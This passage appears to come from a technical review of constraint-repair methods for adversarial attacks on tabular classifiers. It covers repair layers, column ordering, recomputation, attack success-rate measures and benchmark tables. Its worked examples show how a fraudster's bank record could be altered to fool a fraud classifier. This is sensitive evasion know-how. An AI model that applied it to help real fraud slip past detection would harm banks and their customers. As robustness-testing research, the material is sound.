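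They report setting $\epsilon$ to the smallest positive number the computer can represent. Taken literally, this wouldn't work for a bound of 5. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 5 are about 0.0000005 apart, so adding such a tiny number to 5 gives exactly 5. Stoian and Giunchiglia's 2025 paper instead rewrites each strict rule with a chosen precision that takes these limits into account. For amounts in euros and cents, a natural choice is 0.01, so smallest > 5 becomes smallest ≥ 5.01.

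### How many rules elimination can produce

Removing a column with $p$ lower bounds and $q$ upper bounds replaces those $p+q$ rules with up to $p\times q$ new ones. In the worst case, 10 lower and 10 upper bounds become 100 rules, which split evenly into lower and upper bounds on the next column, and removing that column produces 2,500. Another such step produces more than 1.5 million.

Stoian and colleagues didn't encounter this growth, but their datasets were a weak test for it. Their 31 clinical rules average two columns each and involve 62 different columns, so no column appears in more than one rule and elimination has nothing to combine. Rules in the other datasets share only a few columns. On Heloc, for example, seven rules of two columns each cover ten columns. The botnet data, with 360 linear rules, might be a better test.

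### What the generator learns through the layer

A generator can train with the layer in place because the layer is differentiable, which means the program can calculate how a small change in the generator's output would change the repaired record. If a column is within its bounds, its repaired value changes with the generator's value. A clamped column equals one of its bounds, so it changes only when the earlier columns that set that bound change.

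When the layer repairs (40, 55, 60) with the largest payment first, all three repaired values equal the generator's largest payment. Suppose raising the repaired largest, average and smallest payments by one euro would change the loss by −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Raising the generator's largest payment by one euro raises all three, so the loss changes by the sum, 0.3. Small changes to the generator's average or smallest payment have no effect. With Euclidean projection, raising any one of the generator's three payments by one euro would instead change the loss by a third of that sum, 0.1.

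If the bound is a constant, no column receives a gradient from the repaired value. For example, if the layer raises a smallest payment of −5 to 0, changing the −5 to −4 still gives 0.

If every term in the loss uses the repaired record, training doesn't directly favor outputs that are valid before repair. For example, the outputs (40, 55, 60) and (40, 40, 40) have the same loss because the layer turns the first into the second. The generator learns to produce outputs that have a low loss after repair, and the layer may still have to correct many of them. The gradients therefore give only limited support to the blog post's claim that a generator trained this way gradually learns to produce valid records directly. A tester who wants valid outputs before the repair could add a penalty for violations in the generator's raw output.

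### Training with the layer or adding it afterwards

A C- version of a generator applies the repair layer during both training and sampling. The discriminator and the target classifier receive repaired records throughout, so the generator adapts to the repair. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the step that converts records to their original units before the repair must then also be differentiable.

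A P- version adds the layer only at sampling. It needs no retraining and works even on a generator whose internals the tester can't access, or on an existing synthetic table. However, because the generator was trained without the layer, it may produce records that the layer has to change a great deal.

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that supports both versions. It needs only the number of columns and a text file with one rule per line. For the bank record, the first line would be `y_0 - y_1 >= 0`, where `y_0` is the largest payment and `y_1` is the average. To train with the layer, the user attaches it after the network's output layer; otherwise, the user applies it to the finished output.

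### Effect on the quality of the data

A repair could make records valid but less like real data in other ways. Stoian and colleagues tested this on ordinary generators, not attack generators. They measured utility by training classifiers on the generated data and testing them on real data, so a higher score is better. They measured detection by training classifiers to tell generated records from real ones, so a lower score is better. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over five datasets for utility and six for detection.

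| Generator | Utility: no layer | Utility: P- | Utility: C- | Detection: no layer | Detection: P- | Detection: C- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.483 | 0.945 | 0.930 | 0.915 |
| TableGAN | 0.330 | 0.328 | 0.375 | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.898 |
| CTGAN | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.516 | 0.902 | 0.897 | 0.894 |
| TVAE | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.507 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.868 |
| GOGGLE | 0.344 | 0.348 | 0.409 | 0.926 | 0.925 | 0.925 |

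Adding the layer only at sampling hardly changed quality. Across both measures and three ways of scoring them, the P- versions did better than the plain generators in 17 of 30 comparisons, and most differences were very small. Training with the layer helped more, with the C- versions doing better in 28 of the 30 comparisons and GOGGLE's utility rising by 6.5 percentage points.

CTGAN's utility barely changed, however. Detection scores also stayed high for every generator, since meeting a few rules removes only some of the differences between generated and real data. Random guessing gives an F1 score of about 0.5 when a test contains equal numbers of real and generated records, so scores near 0.9 mean that the classifiers could still recognise most generated records.

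The layer tends to move records onto the limit of a rule, which can even help when many real records lie near it. On FSP, the C- versions put an average of 64.2% of their records near the limit, much closer to the real 68.4% than the plain generators came. The share varied widely between models, though, with 75.4% for TableGAN's C- version and only 38.4% for TVAE's. On a dataset where few real records lie on the limit, the same behaviour would make the output less realistic.

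### Choosing the order

The blog post shows how column order affects the repair, using a salary of 50, a bonus of 20 and a total income of 60. The total must equal the salary plus the bonus, a rule the layer treats as two opposite inequalities. If the total comes last, the layer raises it to 70. If the order is total, salary, bonus, the published algorithm keeps the total at 60, because that still leaves room for a valid salary and bonus. It then keeps the salary at 50 and cuts the bonus to 10. The post gives a total of 70 for this order too, which doesn't match the algorithm.

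Stoian and colleagues reason that the columns a generator reproduces best should come first, since the layer is more likely to leave them alone and uses them to correct the rest. They train the generator without the layer, compare its output with the real data, and rank the columns in one of two ways:

- The correlation order adds up each column's correlations with all the others, once in the real data and once in the generated data. The columns with the smallest difference between the two sums come first. Errors can cancel out here: a column with one correlation 0.3 too high and another 0.3 too low gets a perfect score.
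- The density order estimates how likely each record is under the real distribution, uses these estimates to compare the distribution of each column in the real and generated data, and puts the closest matches first.

The order made a clear difference when the generators trained with the layer. The published utility F1 scores, averaged over the five generators, are 0.430 without the layer, 0.436 with a random order, 0.449 with the density order and 0.452 with the correlation order. With a random order, the C- versions of WGAN, CTGAN and TVAE did worse than the plain generators. The scores in the previous table, which use an order picked separately for each generator and dataset, average 0.458. Much of the benefit therefore depends on a good order. The P- versions averaged between 0.426 and 0.428 with all three orders.

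On the clinical data, Stoian and colleagues also ranked the columns by Wasserstein distance and by cause and effect, using a causal graph that a program inferred from the data. Both orders beat a random order in 12 of 15 comparisons on detection and 11 of 15 on utility, but no order was best for every generator.

These experiments tested how well the output resembles real data, but an attack must also stay within a budget and fool a classifier. Dyrmishi and colleagues used a random order for their attack generators, so their results don't show how much a better order would help.

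Columns that the attacker can't change should come first in the repair order. If the original record is valid and the generator copies these columns from it, the layer never alters them, because the other columns have at least one set of values, the original ones, that satisfies the rules. With a random order, the layer could change an applicant's date of birth to fit a wrong value that the generator produced in another column.

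### Valid records that don't fool the classifier

The layer takes no account of the classifier's prediction. An output that fooled the classifier before the repair may no longer do so afterwards. Suppose the bank's classifier labels an account fraudulent if its smallest payment is below 54 euros. The original record has a smallest payment of 42, so the classifier labels it correctly. With a budget of 24, the possible repairs of (40, 55, 60) then lead to different results:

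| Repair | Valid? | Within the budget? | Classifier's label | Successful attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | yes | legitimate | no |
| Largest first | yes | yes | fraudulent | no |
| Average first | yes | yes | legitimate | yes |
| Smallest first | yes | no | legitimate | no |
| Euclidean projection | yes | yes | fraudulent | no |

Only one of the four repairs gives a successful attack. Since the layer is fast, a tester could repair each output in several orders and keep any result that succeeds. This would be especially useful for a generator that produces only one output per original record.

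Training with the layer lets the generator account for the repair, because the adversarial term then uses the classifier's prediction for the repaired record. This doesn't guarantee success, but both versions raised the success rate in most of the tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

The successful record, (55, 55, 55), isn't realistic because this fraudster can't erase the old payment of 42. The linear rules that compare a record with the original (here largest ≥ 50 and smallest ≤ 42) would exclude it. To use the same layer for every account, the tester can add the original values as extra columns and place them first in the order.

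With these rules, repairing the largest payment first turns (40, 55, 60) into (50, 50, 42), and so does the projection. The other two orders give (55, 55, 42). Neither record belongs to any account. The rule that excludes both allows either of two alternatives, which a list of linear inequalities can't express.

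## Rules with alternatives, equalities and products

A list of linear inequalities can't express several kinds of rule, including two-alternative rules like the bank's, conditional rules, gaps between permitted values, and products.

### What linear rules can't express

If two records meet a list of linear inequalities, so does every record on the straight line between them. Many real rules lack this property. In the house-price data that Stoian and Giunchiglia use, a house must cost more than $400,000 in postcode 98004 or 98005, and more than $225,000 in postcodes 98006 to 98008. A $300,000 house is valid in 98003 and in 98007. The record halfway between these two is a $300,000 house in 98005, which breaks the first rule. Any list of linear inequalities that allows the two valid houses must also allow the invalid one.

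Products cause the same problem. Ten connections of 500 bytes total 5,000 bytes, and 20 connections of 100 bytes total 2,000. The record halfway between these two has 15 connections, 300 bytes per connection and a total of 3,500, but 15 × 300 is 4,500.

### The Disjunctive Refinement Layer

Stoian and Giunchiglia's Disjunctive Refinement Layer handles any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". The tester first rewrites each rule as a disjunction, a set of inequalities at least one of which must hold. The first postcode rule becomes "the postcode is below 98004, or above 98005, or the price is above $400,000". The layer then repairs the columns in a fixed order, as the linear layer does, but a column can have several separate permitted intervals.

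The paper's example has five columns and three rules:

$$x_5\ge x_1,\qquad (x_5\le x_2\ \text{ or }\ x_5\ge x_3),\qquad x_5\le x_4.$$

The value of $x_5$ must lie between $x_1$ and $x_4$, and the middle rule excludes values between $x_2$ and $x_3$. If the first four columns are 0, 2, 5 and 8, then $x_5$ must lie in 0–2 or 5–8.

The layer repairs $x_5$ last, so the other columns must have values that allow at least one valid value of $x_5$. A program derives the rules for those columns in advance, using a generalised form of Fourier–Motzkin elimination. It combines a rule that sets a lower bound on $x_5$ with one that sets an upper bound. The resulting rule requires that either the lower bound is no greater than the upper bound, or one of the remaining alternatives in the two original rules holds.

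1. Combining $x_5\ge x_1$ with $x_5\le x_4$ gives $x_1\le x_4$.
2. Combining $x_5\ge x_1$ with the gap rule gives "$x_1\le x_2$ or $x_5\ge x_3$". This still contains $x_5$, but only with a lower bound.
3. Combining that result with $x_5\le x_4$ gives "$x_1\le x_2$ or $x_3\le x_4$".

In other words, the range from $x_1$ to $x_4$ must not lie entirely inside the gap. Suppose the generator outputs 3, 2, 5 and 4 for the first four columns. Then $x_5$ would have to be between 3 and 4, but everything between 2 and 5 is forbidden. The derived rules make the layer raise $x_4$ from 4 to 5, so $x_5$ can only be 5.

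Several gaps can also together rule out every value for a column. If a column must lie between 3 and 6, a gap from 2 to 5 leaves 5–6 and a gap from 4 to 7 leaves 3–4, but both gaps together leave no allowed value. The program detects this by raising the lower bound from 3 to 5 and then to 7, above the upper limit of 6. As with linear rules, the number of derived rules can grow very quickly.

To repair a value, the layer looks for the nearest boundary on each side that meets all the rules, and moves the value to the closer one. In a tie, it chooses the higher one. With the permitted intervals 0–2 and 5–8, this gives:

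| Generator's value | Repaired value |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 3.4 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 5 |
| 3.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 |

Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that the repaired record always meets the rules, provided they don't contradict each other.

The layer can now enforce the missing bank rule. If the average must stay at least one cent away from the other two values unless all three are equal, repairing (40, 55, 60) with the largest payment first gives (50, 49.99, 42). This record is valid, and some account could have it. But the fraudster would have to add at least 1,497 payments to raise the three-payment account's average to 49.99 without any payment exceeding 50, and few attackers would bother to do that.

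### Small changes that become jumps

When the generator's output moves from 3.4 to 3.6, the repaired value jumps from 2 to 5. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump, because the repaired value is constant on either side of 3.5 and its slope there is zero. If the boundaries are other columns, as in the five-column example, the repaired value follows $x_2$ on one side and $x_3$ on the other, and the slopes still don't reflect the jump.

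Suppose the classifier makes a mistake at 5 but not at 2. A generator that outputs 3.4 is just on the wrong side, but that column's gradient does not push the value up. Updates from other records may still move it across.

*DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) addresses a related problem with a layer that finds the nearest valid output across all columns at once. The solution can change discontinuously, so the layer outputs the exact solution but takes the gradient from a smoothed version of the problem. In the paper's example, the permitted intervals are 0–3 and 7–10, and the layer moves 4.5 to 3. The output still jumps from 3 to 7 when the input passes 5, because the smoothing only changes the gradient, to make it more useful for training.

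Jumps are a particular problem for an attack with a small budget. Suppose the original value is 1.8, the budget is 2, and no other column changes. An output of 3.6 is within the budget, at 1.8 from the original, but the repair moves it to 5, which is 3.2 away. Even an exact projection would do this. Projection is guaranteed never to move a record further from a valid original only when the valid set has no gaps or dents.

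*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) defines a permitted change as one that stays within the budget and meets the rules. A tester can enforce both by adding the budget to the repair's list of rules. If the budget limits each column separately, it consists of linear inequalities, here $-0.2\le x_5\le 3.8$. This excludes the interval 5–8, so the layer moves 3.6 to 2. The original record meets both the rules and the budget, so the extended list always has a solution. An L2 budget isn't linear, so the tester would have to check it afterwards.

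A larger budget may allow a repair into either interval. The tester could then repair the record once into each and run both versions through the classifier to see which succeeds, so the choice of interval wouldn't depend on whether the generator produced 3.4 or 3.6.

### Results on generated data

Stoian and Giunchiglia tested the layer on the 25 combinations of generator and dataset described earlier, more than half of which had violation rates above 50% without it. Adding the layer eliminated all violations. Many of the original violations involved rules with alternatives. In 13 combinations, the original violation rate was above 25% even when counting only those rules.

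The layer also made the generated data more useful for training classifiers. On the four datasets with a classification task, F1 rose in 19 of 20 cases. The largest gain was 21.4 percentage points (written as 21.4% in the paper), when GOGGLE's score on a small cervical-cancer dataset rose from 0.039 to 0.253, which is still poor. The gain was at least 3.5 points in just over half of the cases. Discarding invalid records instead of using the layer lowered F1 in 17 of the 20 cases.

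These gains may be slightly overstated, because Stoian and Giunchiglia tried three column orders for each generator with the layer and kept the best, but made no such selection for the plain generators. The comparison with the linear layer is fairer, since they chose its column order the same way. The new layer had a higher F1 in 13 of 20 cases, a statistically significant difference, but its advantage on the other two measures wasn't significant.

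The house rules also show how easily a pattern in the data can be treated as a rule. The researchers wrote them from background knowledge and kept those that every record satisfied, but a house in ZIP code 98005 could still sell for $390,000.

### Where column-by-column repair does badly

In the cervical-cancer data, a patient who smokes more than zero packs a day must be marked as a smoker. Suppose the generator outputs 0.02 packs a day and a smoking status of 0. If the layer repairs the number of packs first, it keeps the 0.02, because a valid smoking status still exists, and then changes the status from 0 to 1. Lowering the number of packs to 0 would have been a smaller change. Repairing the status first would produce that smaller change here, but no fixed order does so for every record.

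Pal and Li's method avoids this by minimising the total change across all columns. It forms every possible combination of one alternative from each rule and solves a single optimisation problem that covers them all. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rules. On a simulated cooling system with seven conditional rules, the repair took about 29 milliseconds per record, or 29 seconds per 1,000. In Stoian and Giunchiglia's tests, which used different tasks and computers, the Disjunctive Refinement Layer added less than 0.1 seconds per 1,000 records.

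Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) independently tested the Disjunctive Refinement Layer in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*. They generated random rules with alternatives and trained networks to predict outputs that had to meet them. With two rules per column, the average error was about 38% higher with the layer than without it. An exact solver that moved each finished prediction to the nearest valid one reduced the error by about 3%. With more than two rules per column, the program that derives the layer's extra rules ran out of time, but the solver handled every case.

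The layer was active during training, while the solver only corrected finished predictions, so the poor result could come from the column-by-column repair or from training through it. But the time-outs confirm that dense rules are a practical problem, which the datasets used to test the linear layer barely covered.

### Alternatives in attacks

All of these tests concern data generation or prediction. No published attack seems to use the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, so its effect on attack success is unknown.

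The most similar method is the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, which uses denial constraints mined from the data. At least one of the comparisons in each constraint must be false, so these are also rules with alternatives. When an altered record breaks them, the attack can repair it with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of logical conditions. In their review, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that attacks enforced rules by projection more often than with solvers of this kind.

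A solver could also repair the output of a trained generator, as a P- version does. Training the generator through the solver would be harder because an ordinary solver doesn't provide a gradient.

### Recomputing one column from the others

The Disjunctive Refinement Layer can enforce linear equalities, but not rules that multiply columns together. The simplest repair for these rules is to calculate one column from the others. The attack by Simonetto and colleagues does this when a rule defines one column by a formula.

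Suppose a generator outputs 12 connections, 190 bytes per connection and a total of 2,500 bytes. There are three ways to make the product correct:

| Column to recompute | Result | Still a whole number? |
|---|---|---|
| Total bytes | 12 × 190 = 2,280 | yes |
| Bytes per connection | 2,500 / 12 ≈ 208.3 | no |
| Connections | 2,500 / 190 ≈ 13.2 | no |

Rounding 208.3 to 208 doesn't help, because 12 × 208 is 2,496. It is therefore safest to recompute the column that the formula obtains by multiplying or adding whole numbers. (If the column stores an average, 208.3 is fine.)

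The recomputed value can still break another rule. If total bytes must also equal bytes sent plus bytes received, and the generator outputs 2,300 bytes sent, a recomputed total of 2,280 would require −20 bytes received. Limits on the recomputed column also have to apply to the columns used to calculate it. If the maximum total is 2,000 bytes and there are 12 connections, there can be at most 166 bytes per connection. The tester has to avoid circular formulas, in which two columns are each calculated from the other.

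Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, build a whole attack around recomputation. FENCE doesn't train a generator but alters each record step by step. The tester first groups columns that have to change together into families and chooses one representative for each family. At each step, the attack:

1. finds the changeable column with the largest gradient;
2. changes the representative, if that column belongs to a family, and recomputes the family's other columns;
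3. halves the change and tries again if the record is now outside the budget.

FENCE changes a column independently if it belongs to no family. For a ratio $x_i=x_j/x_k$, FENCE changes $x_j$, keeps $x_k$ fixed and recomputes $x_i$. Another type of family contains the count, total, minimum, maximum and average for a set of events. When the attack adds an event, it updates all five.

This approach works well for the bank account. Adding a payment of 57 to the three-payment account raises the total from 135 to 192 euros, and recomputing the other columns gives the realistic record (57, 48, 42). Recomputation gives this record directly because it starts from an action the fraudster can take, while a repair layer starts from three numbers that may not describe any possible account.

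The quality of the result depends on the families, which someone has to define for each application. The printed algorithm also sets the size and direction of the change from the representative's own gradient, which ignores the effect of the recomputed columns. If $G$ is the score that the attack tries to lower, the full effect of changing $x_j$ in the ratio is

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_j}+\frac{1}{x_k}\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_i}.$$

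Suppose each extra byte in the total lowers the score by 0.01, but each extra byte per connection raises it by 0.30. With 12 connections, adding 12 bytes to the total adds one byte per connection, so the score changes by −0.12 + 0.30 = +0.18. FENCE would add the bytes, although this makes the attack worse. A generator trained with the recomputation built in accounts for both effects, because training differentiates through the formula.

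Another option is to reduce the violations gradually. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) applies this to the loan data, with a penalty equal to the sum of the squared violations of six relations. It reports that its adversarial examples are as effective at fooling the network as those from earlier constrained attacks, with much smaller violations. Like other penalties, this one doesn't replace an exact repair.

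### Conditioning on an equality

Recomputation puts the whole correction into one column. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, spread it according to how much each column varies. They assume that the model produces a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Instead of drawing a record and then repairing it, they restrict the distribution to records that satisfy the equalities $Az=k$ and draw from that. The restricted distribution has the mean

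$$\mu+\Sigma A^{\top}(A\Sigma A^{\top})^{-1}(k-A\mu).$$

For example, suppose mortgage debt and card debt must add up to 150 euros. The model's means are 100 and 40, with standard deviations of 10 and 5, and the two columns are uncorrelated. The sum is 10 euros too low. The variances are 100 and 25, so the mortgage receives four fifths of the correction:

| Method | Mortgage | Card debt |
|---|---|---|
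| Repair column by column, mortgage first | 100 | 50 |
| Euclidean projection | 105 | 45 |
| Condition the distribution | 108 | 42 |

All three results satisfy the equality, but the last is the most probable under the model's distribution. Li and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets and three scientific applications, and report that it generated better data than the alternatives in every case.

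They didn't test attacks, and the method can't be applied directly to an AdvDGM that outputs a single record instead of a distribution. The formula would still repair the record if the generator's output replaced $\mu$ and weights chosen by the tester replaced the variances. A column with a weight of zero would stay unchanged, which suits a value that the attacker can't alter. The tester would have to enforce inequalities and whole-number rules separately, since the correction can push a debt below zero or produce fractions of a cent.

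## Measuring success and choosing between attacks

A valid record is useful to a tester only if it fools the classifier. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of original records for which the attack yields a valid, misclassified example within the budget. Dyrmishi and colleagues used it in 2024 to compare AdvDGMs with and without the repair layer, and to compare them with three attacks that run a separate search for each record. The generators' measured performance depends a lot on the counting method.

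### Five scores for one attack

Suppose a tester attacks 100 fraudulent accounts. The bank's classifier already labels 20 of them "legitimate" before anyone alters them.

| Accounts | Label before the attack | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | correct | wrong label, valid, within the budget |
| 15 | correct | wrong label, but invalid |
| 5 | correct | wrong label, valid, but over the budget |
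| 30 | correct | still the correct label |
| 12 | wrong | still the wrong label, valid, within the budget |
| 3 | wrong | now the correct label, valid, within the budget |
| 5 | wrong | still the wrong label, but invalid |

Researchers could publish any of these figures for the attack:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Misclassified records, with no checks | 67% |
| Valid, misclassified records within the budget, out of all 100 | 42% |
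| Valid records within the budget whose label changed, out of all 100 | 33% |
| New successes, out of the 80 records with a correct label | 37.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 50% |

The last row follows *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, which doesn't attack records that are already misclassified and counts every failed attack as a correct classification. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* reports robust accuracy and the size of the rule violations separately, so its results aren't comparable with any score that requires validity.

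Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a success as a valid record within the budget that makes the classifier "change its prediction", which is the 33% measure. *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (Dyrmishi, 2024), a thesis that covers part of the same experiment, counts records that the classifier labels wrongly, which is closer to the 42% measure. The reported success rates fit the thesis's definition better. In 5 of 12 tests, one generator's success rate equals the clean error rate, which is the share of unaltered records that the classifier already gets wrong. An attack that returned every record unchanged would have exactly this success rate by the 42% measure.

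So the clean error rate $e$ is the score to beat. At most $e$ of the successes can come from records that were already misclassified, so an attack with success rate $s$ must have fooled the classifier on at least

$$\frac{s-e}{1-e}$$

of the records it had labelled correctly. In the example, this gives $(0.42-0.20)/0.80=27.5\%$, while the true figure is 37.5%.

### The generators with and without the repair layer

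Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked three neural networks for tabular data (TorchRLN, VIME and TabTransformer) on four datasets: the web address data (URL), the credit line data (Heloc), the steel-plate fault data (FSP) and the clinical data (WiDS), where the classifier predicts diabetes. They left out the loan data because some of its rules are non-linear. They also extended the layer to handle some if-else rules for these tests.

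The AdvDGMs were based on WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN and TVAE. In the thesis, Dyrmishi also tried GOGGLE but got no successful examples from it. Each cell below gives the success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs, for the plain version, the P- version (layer added only at sampling) and the C- version (layer active in both training and sampling).

| Classifier and dataset | Clean error | WGAN | TableGAN | CTGAN | TVAE |
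|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchRLN, URL | 4 | 73 / 73 / 52 | 14 / 14 / 9 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| TorchRLN, WiDS | 19 | 3 / 7 / 17 | 3 / 17 / 12 | 1 / 19 / 16 | 0 / 12 / 10 |
| TorchRLN, Heloc | 28 | 31 / 93 / 46 | 15 / 28 / 9 | 18 / 28 / 37 | 18 / 32 / 60 |
| TorchRLN, FSP | 24 | 30 / 70 / 73 | 8 / 28 / 27 | 2 / 6 / 32 | 6 / 23 / 28 |
| VIME, URL | 6 | 32 / 34 / 15 | 8 / 8 / 8 | 4 / 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
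| VIME, WiDS | 19 | 2 / 16 / 8 | 2 / 12 / 12 | 2 / 18 / 14 | 0 / 11 / 10 |
| VIME, Heloc | 26 | 34 / 77 / 75 | 7 / 18 / 12 | 22 / 26 / 27 | 16 / 28 / 27 |
| VIME, FSP | 37 | 20 / 50 / 50 | 13 / 38 / 38 | 14 / 37 / 37 | 9 / 35 / 37 |
| TabTransformer, URL | 9 | 59 / 60 / 60 | 9 / 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 / 7 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| TabTransformer, WiDS | 22 | 4 / 22 / 18 | 2 / 20 / 14 | 3 / 22 / 20 | 0 / 14 / 12 |
| TabTransformer, Heloc | 28 | 33 / 73 / 95 | 13 / 22 / 27 | 18 / 26 / 32 | 17 / 28 / 28 |
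| TabTransformer, FSP | 35 | 25 / 45 / 54 | 13 / 47 / 43 | 7 / 46 / 46 | 13 / 42 / 43 |

The P- versions beat the plain ones in 38 of 48 cases and tie in the other ten. All ten ties are on URL, where the plain generators rarely broke rules, so the layer had little to repair. Dyrmishi and colleagues report 37 wins for the C- versions, but the printed table shows 38 wins, six ties and four losses. The largest gain is 62 percentage points, which WGAN reaches twice on Heloc, going from 31% to 93% against TorchRLN with the P- version and from 33% to 95% against TabTransformer with the C- version.

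These counts make the generators look better than they are. In 23 of the P- versions' 38 wins, the improved attack doesn't exceed the clean error rate. Against TorchRLN on Heloc, for example, the layer raises CTGAN's success rate from 18% to 28%, but a tester would also get 28% by submitting the original records. Across all 48 cases, 9 plain attacks, 18 P- attacks and 23 C- attacks exceed the clean error rate, some by only one percentage point.

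Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that only the WGAN attacks raise the error significantly, which is nearly right. The C- version of TVAE also reaches a 60% error rate against TorchRLN on Heloc, where the clean error rate is 28%. Several other attacks exceed the clean error rate by 7 to 12 points against TabTransformer on FSP, but the FSP test set has only about 200 records, so each point is about two records. No generator exceeds the clean error rate on WiDS.

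### Variation between runs

The thesis gives standard deviations for the TorchRLN tests, and some are large. On Heloc, the P- version of WGAN succeeds 93% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The C- version averages 46% with a standard deviation of 33 points, so a tester who trained it once might have found a dangerous attack or a useless one. The plain version averages 31% with a standard deviation of 16 points. This counts as one of the C- wins, but five runs with this much spread can't establish that the C- version is better.

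The thesis text reports an average improvement of 0.57 for the P- versions and 0.25 for the C- versions, but its own table doesn't support these figures. Over the cases that improved, the table gives averages of about 0.19 and 0.18. In the full comparison, the P- version scores higher in 20 cases and the C- version in 15, with 13 ties. Dyrmishi says the reason for the inconsistent results is unknown. Since the P- version needs no retraining, it makes sense to try it first and train a C- version only if there is time.

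### The budget, and the failure on WiDS

The perturbation budget is almost certainly 0.5, although Dyrmishi and colleagues give it as 0.05 in the definition of success and 0.5 above the results. The thesis is also inconsistent, with 0.5 in the text reporting the results and 0.05 in the caption. But it lists the tested budgets as 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and explains that GOGGLE failed because it couldn't produce records within 0.5.

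If every column runs from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows one column to change by half its range, or 25 columns by a tenth each. If one-hot columns count in full, this budget doesn't allow any change of category, because switching categories changes two columns by 1 each, an L2 distance of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

The number of columns may also explain the failure on WiDS. These generators output a whole new record rather than a change to add to the original, so they have to reproduce even the columns that the attack has no reason to alter. WiDS has 100 continuous columns. If a generator reproduces each of them with a typical error of 0.05, the distance is already $0.05\times\sqrt{100}=0.5$, which uses up the budget before the generator makes any change that helps the attack. With Heloc's 16 continuous columns, the same error gives a distance of only 0.2.

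The scores fit this explanation. Every record is valid after the repair, so a P- attack can fail only because a record is over the budget or because the classifier labels it correctly. The P- version of WGAN scores 7% against TorchRLN on WiDS, below the 19% that unchanged records would score. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report how many records exceeded the budget, a count that would confirm or refute the explanation.

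There is a cheap remedy for records over the budget. With linear rules, every record between the valid original $x$ and the valid altered record $\tilde x$ is valid too, so a tester can shrink the change until it fits:

$$x+t\,(\tilde x-x),\qquad t=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\epsilon}{\|\tilde x-x\|_2}\right).$$

Suppose the budget is 8 euros and a generator turns the bank record (50, 45, 42) into (80, 57, 42), which is 32.3 euros away. Then $t\approx0.25$, and the shrunken record, 8 euros away, is about (57.4, 48.0, 42). It may no longer fool the classifier, but the generator's original output was certain to count as a failure because it exceeded the budget. Whole-number columns would need rounding and another check. The published descriptions of the experiment include no such step.

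Dyrmishi suspects that WGAN does best because it scales its data the way the target classifiers do, with continuous columns from 0 to 1 and one-hot categories, but this can't be the full explanation. TableGAN also scales columns by their minimum and maximum, and FSP has no categorical columns, so scaling should give neither generator an advantage there. Yet against TorchRLN on FSP, the P- version of WGAN reaches 70% and the P- version of TableGAN only 28%.

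### How the rival attacks handle rules

The three competing attacks in the 2024 comparison start from the original record and search for a better one, so they don't have to reproduce the columns they leave unchanged.

**CPGD** (constrained projected gradient descent) is a version of PGD that accounts for the rules. It climbs the slope of

$$\text{classifier's error}-\text{sum of the rule penalties}$$

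and after each step moves the record back within the budget. The difficulty is that both terms share one number. A step that increases the error may also increase a penalty, so the search can end at a record that fools the classifier but breaks a rule, or at a valid one with the correct label.

**CAPGD** (constrained adaptive PGD) uses the same objective as CPGD, but it starts with steps twice as long as the budget and halves them when progress stalls, while CPGD shortens its steps on a fixed schedule. Each step keeps part of the previous step's direction, and after each step CAPGD recomputes any column that a rule defines by a formula. It runs the search twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, in case the first search gets stuck among invalid records. It still relies on penalties to satisfy inequalities, so its results need a final check.

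**MOEVA** is a genetic search. It keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects the best for the next round. It scores each candidate separately on three objectives: the classifier's error, the distance from the original, and the total rule penalty. Suppose the classifier gives (48, 49, 42) and (57, 48, 42) the same low probability of fraud. The first is closer to the original but breaks a rule, while the second breaks none. Neither is better on every objective, so both can stay in the population. This means the search can reach a valid record by altering an invalid one. MOEVA needs no gradients, so it also works on decision trees and with rules that have no useful slope.

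**CAA** (constrained adaptive attack) runs CAPGD on every record and then MOEVA on those where CAPGD failed. A 2023 version by Simonetto and colleagues also ran CPGD, but in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, CAPGD succeeded on all 132 records where CPGD did. CAPGD and MOEVA complement each other better. In a comparison that also included a third attack, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 records and only MOEVA on 953. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* also uses CAPGD and MOEVA, to test a newer type of classifier.

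These attacks also need different kinds of access to the classifier. An AdvDGM needs the classifier's gradients while the AdvDGM is being trained but no access to the classifier afterwards, and it makes one attempt per record. CPGD and CAPGD need the gradients for each record they attack. MOEVA needs only the classifier's outputs, but at a common setting of 100 rounds with 100 new candidates each, it evaluates about 10,000 candidates per record.

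### Generators against search

The table gives success rates in per cent from the 2024 comparison. Dyrmishi and colleagues didn't test CAA.

| Classifier and dataset | Clean error | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | Best WGAN version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchRLN, URL | 4 | 94 | 83 | 86 | 73 |
| TorchRLN, WiDS | 19 | 45 | 41 | 45 | 17 |
| TorchRLN, Heloc | 28 | 27 | 32 | 99 | 93 |
| TorchRLN, FSP | 24 | 23 | 25 | 92 | 73 |
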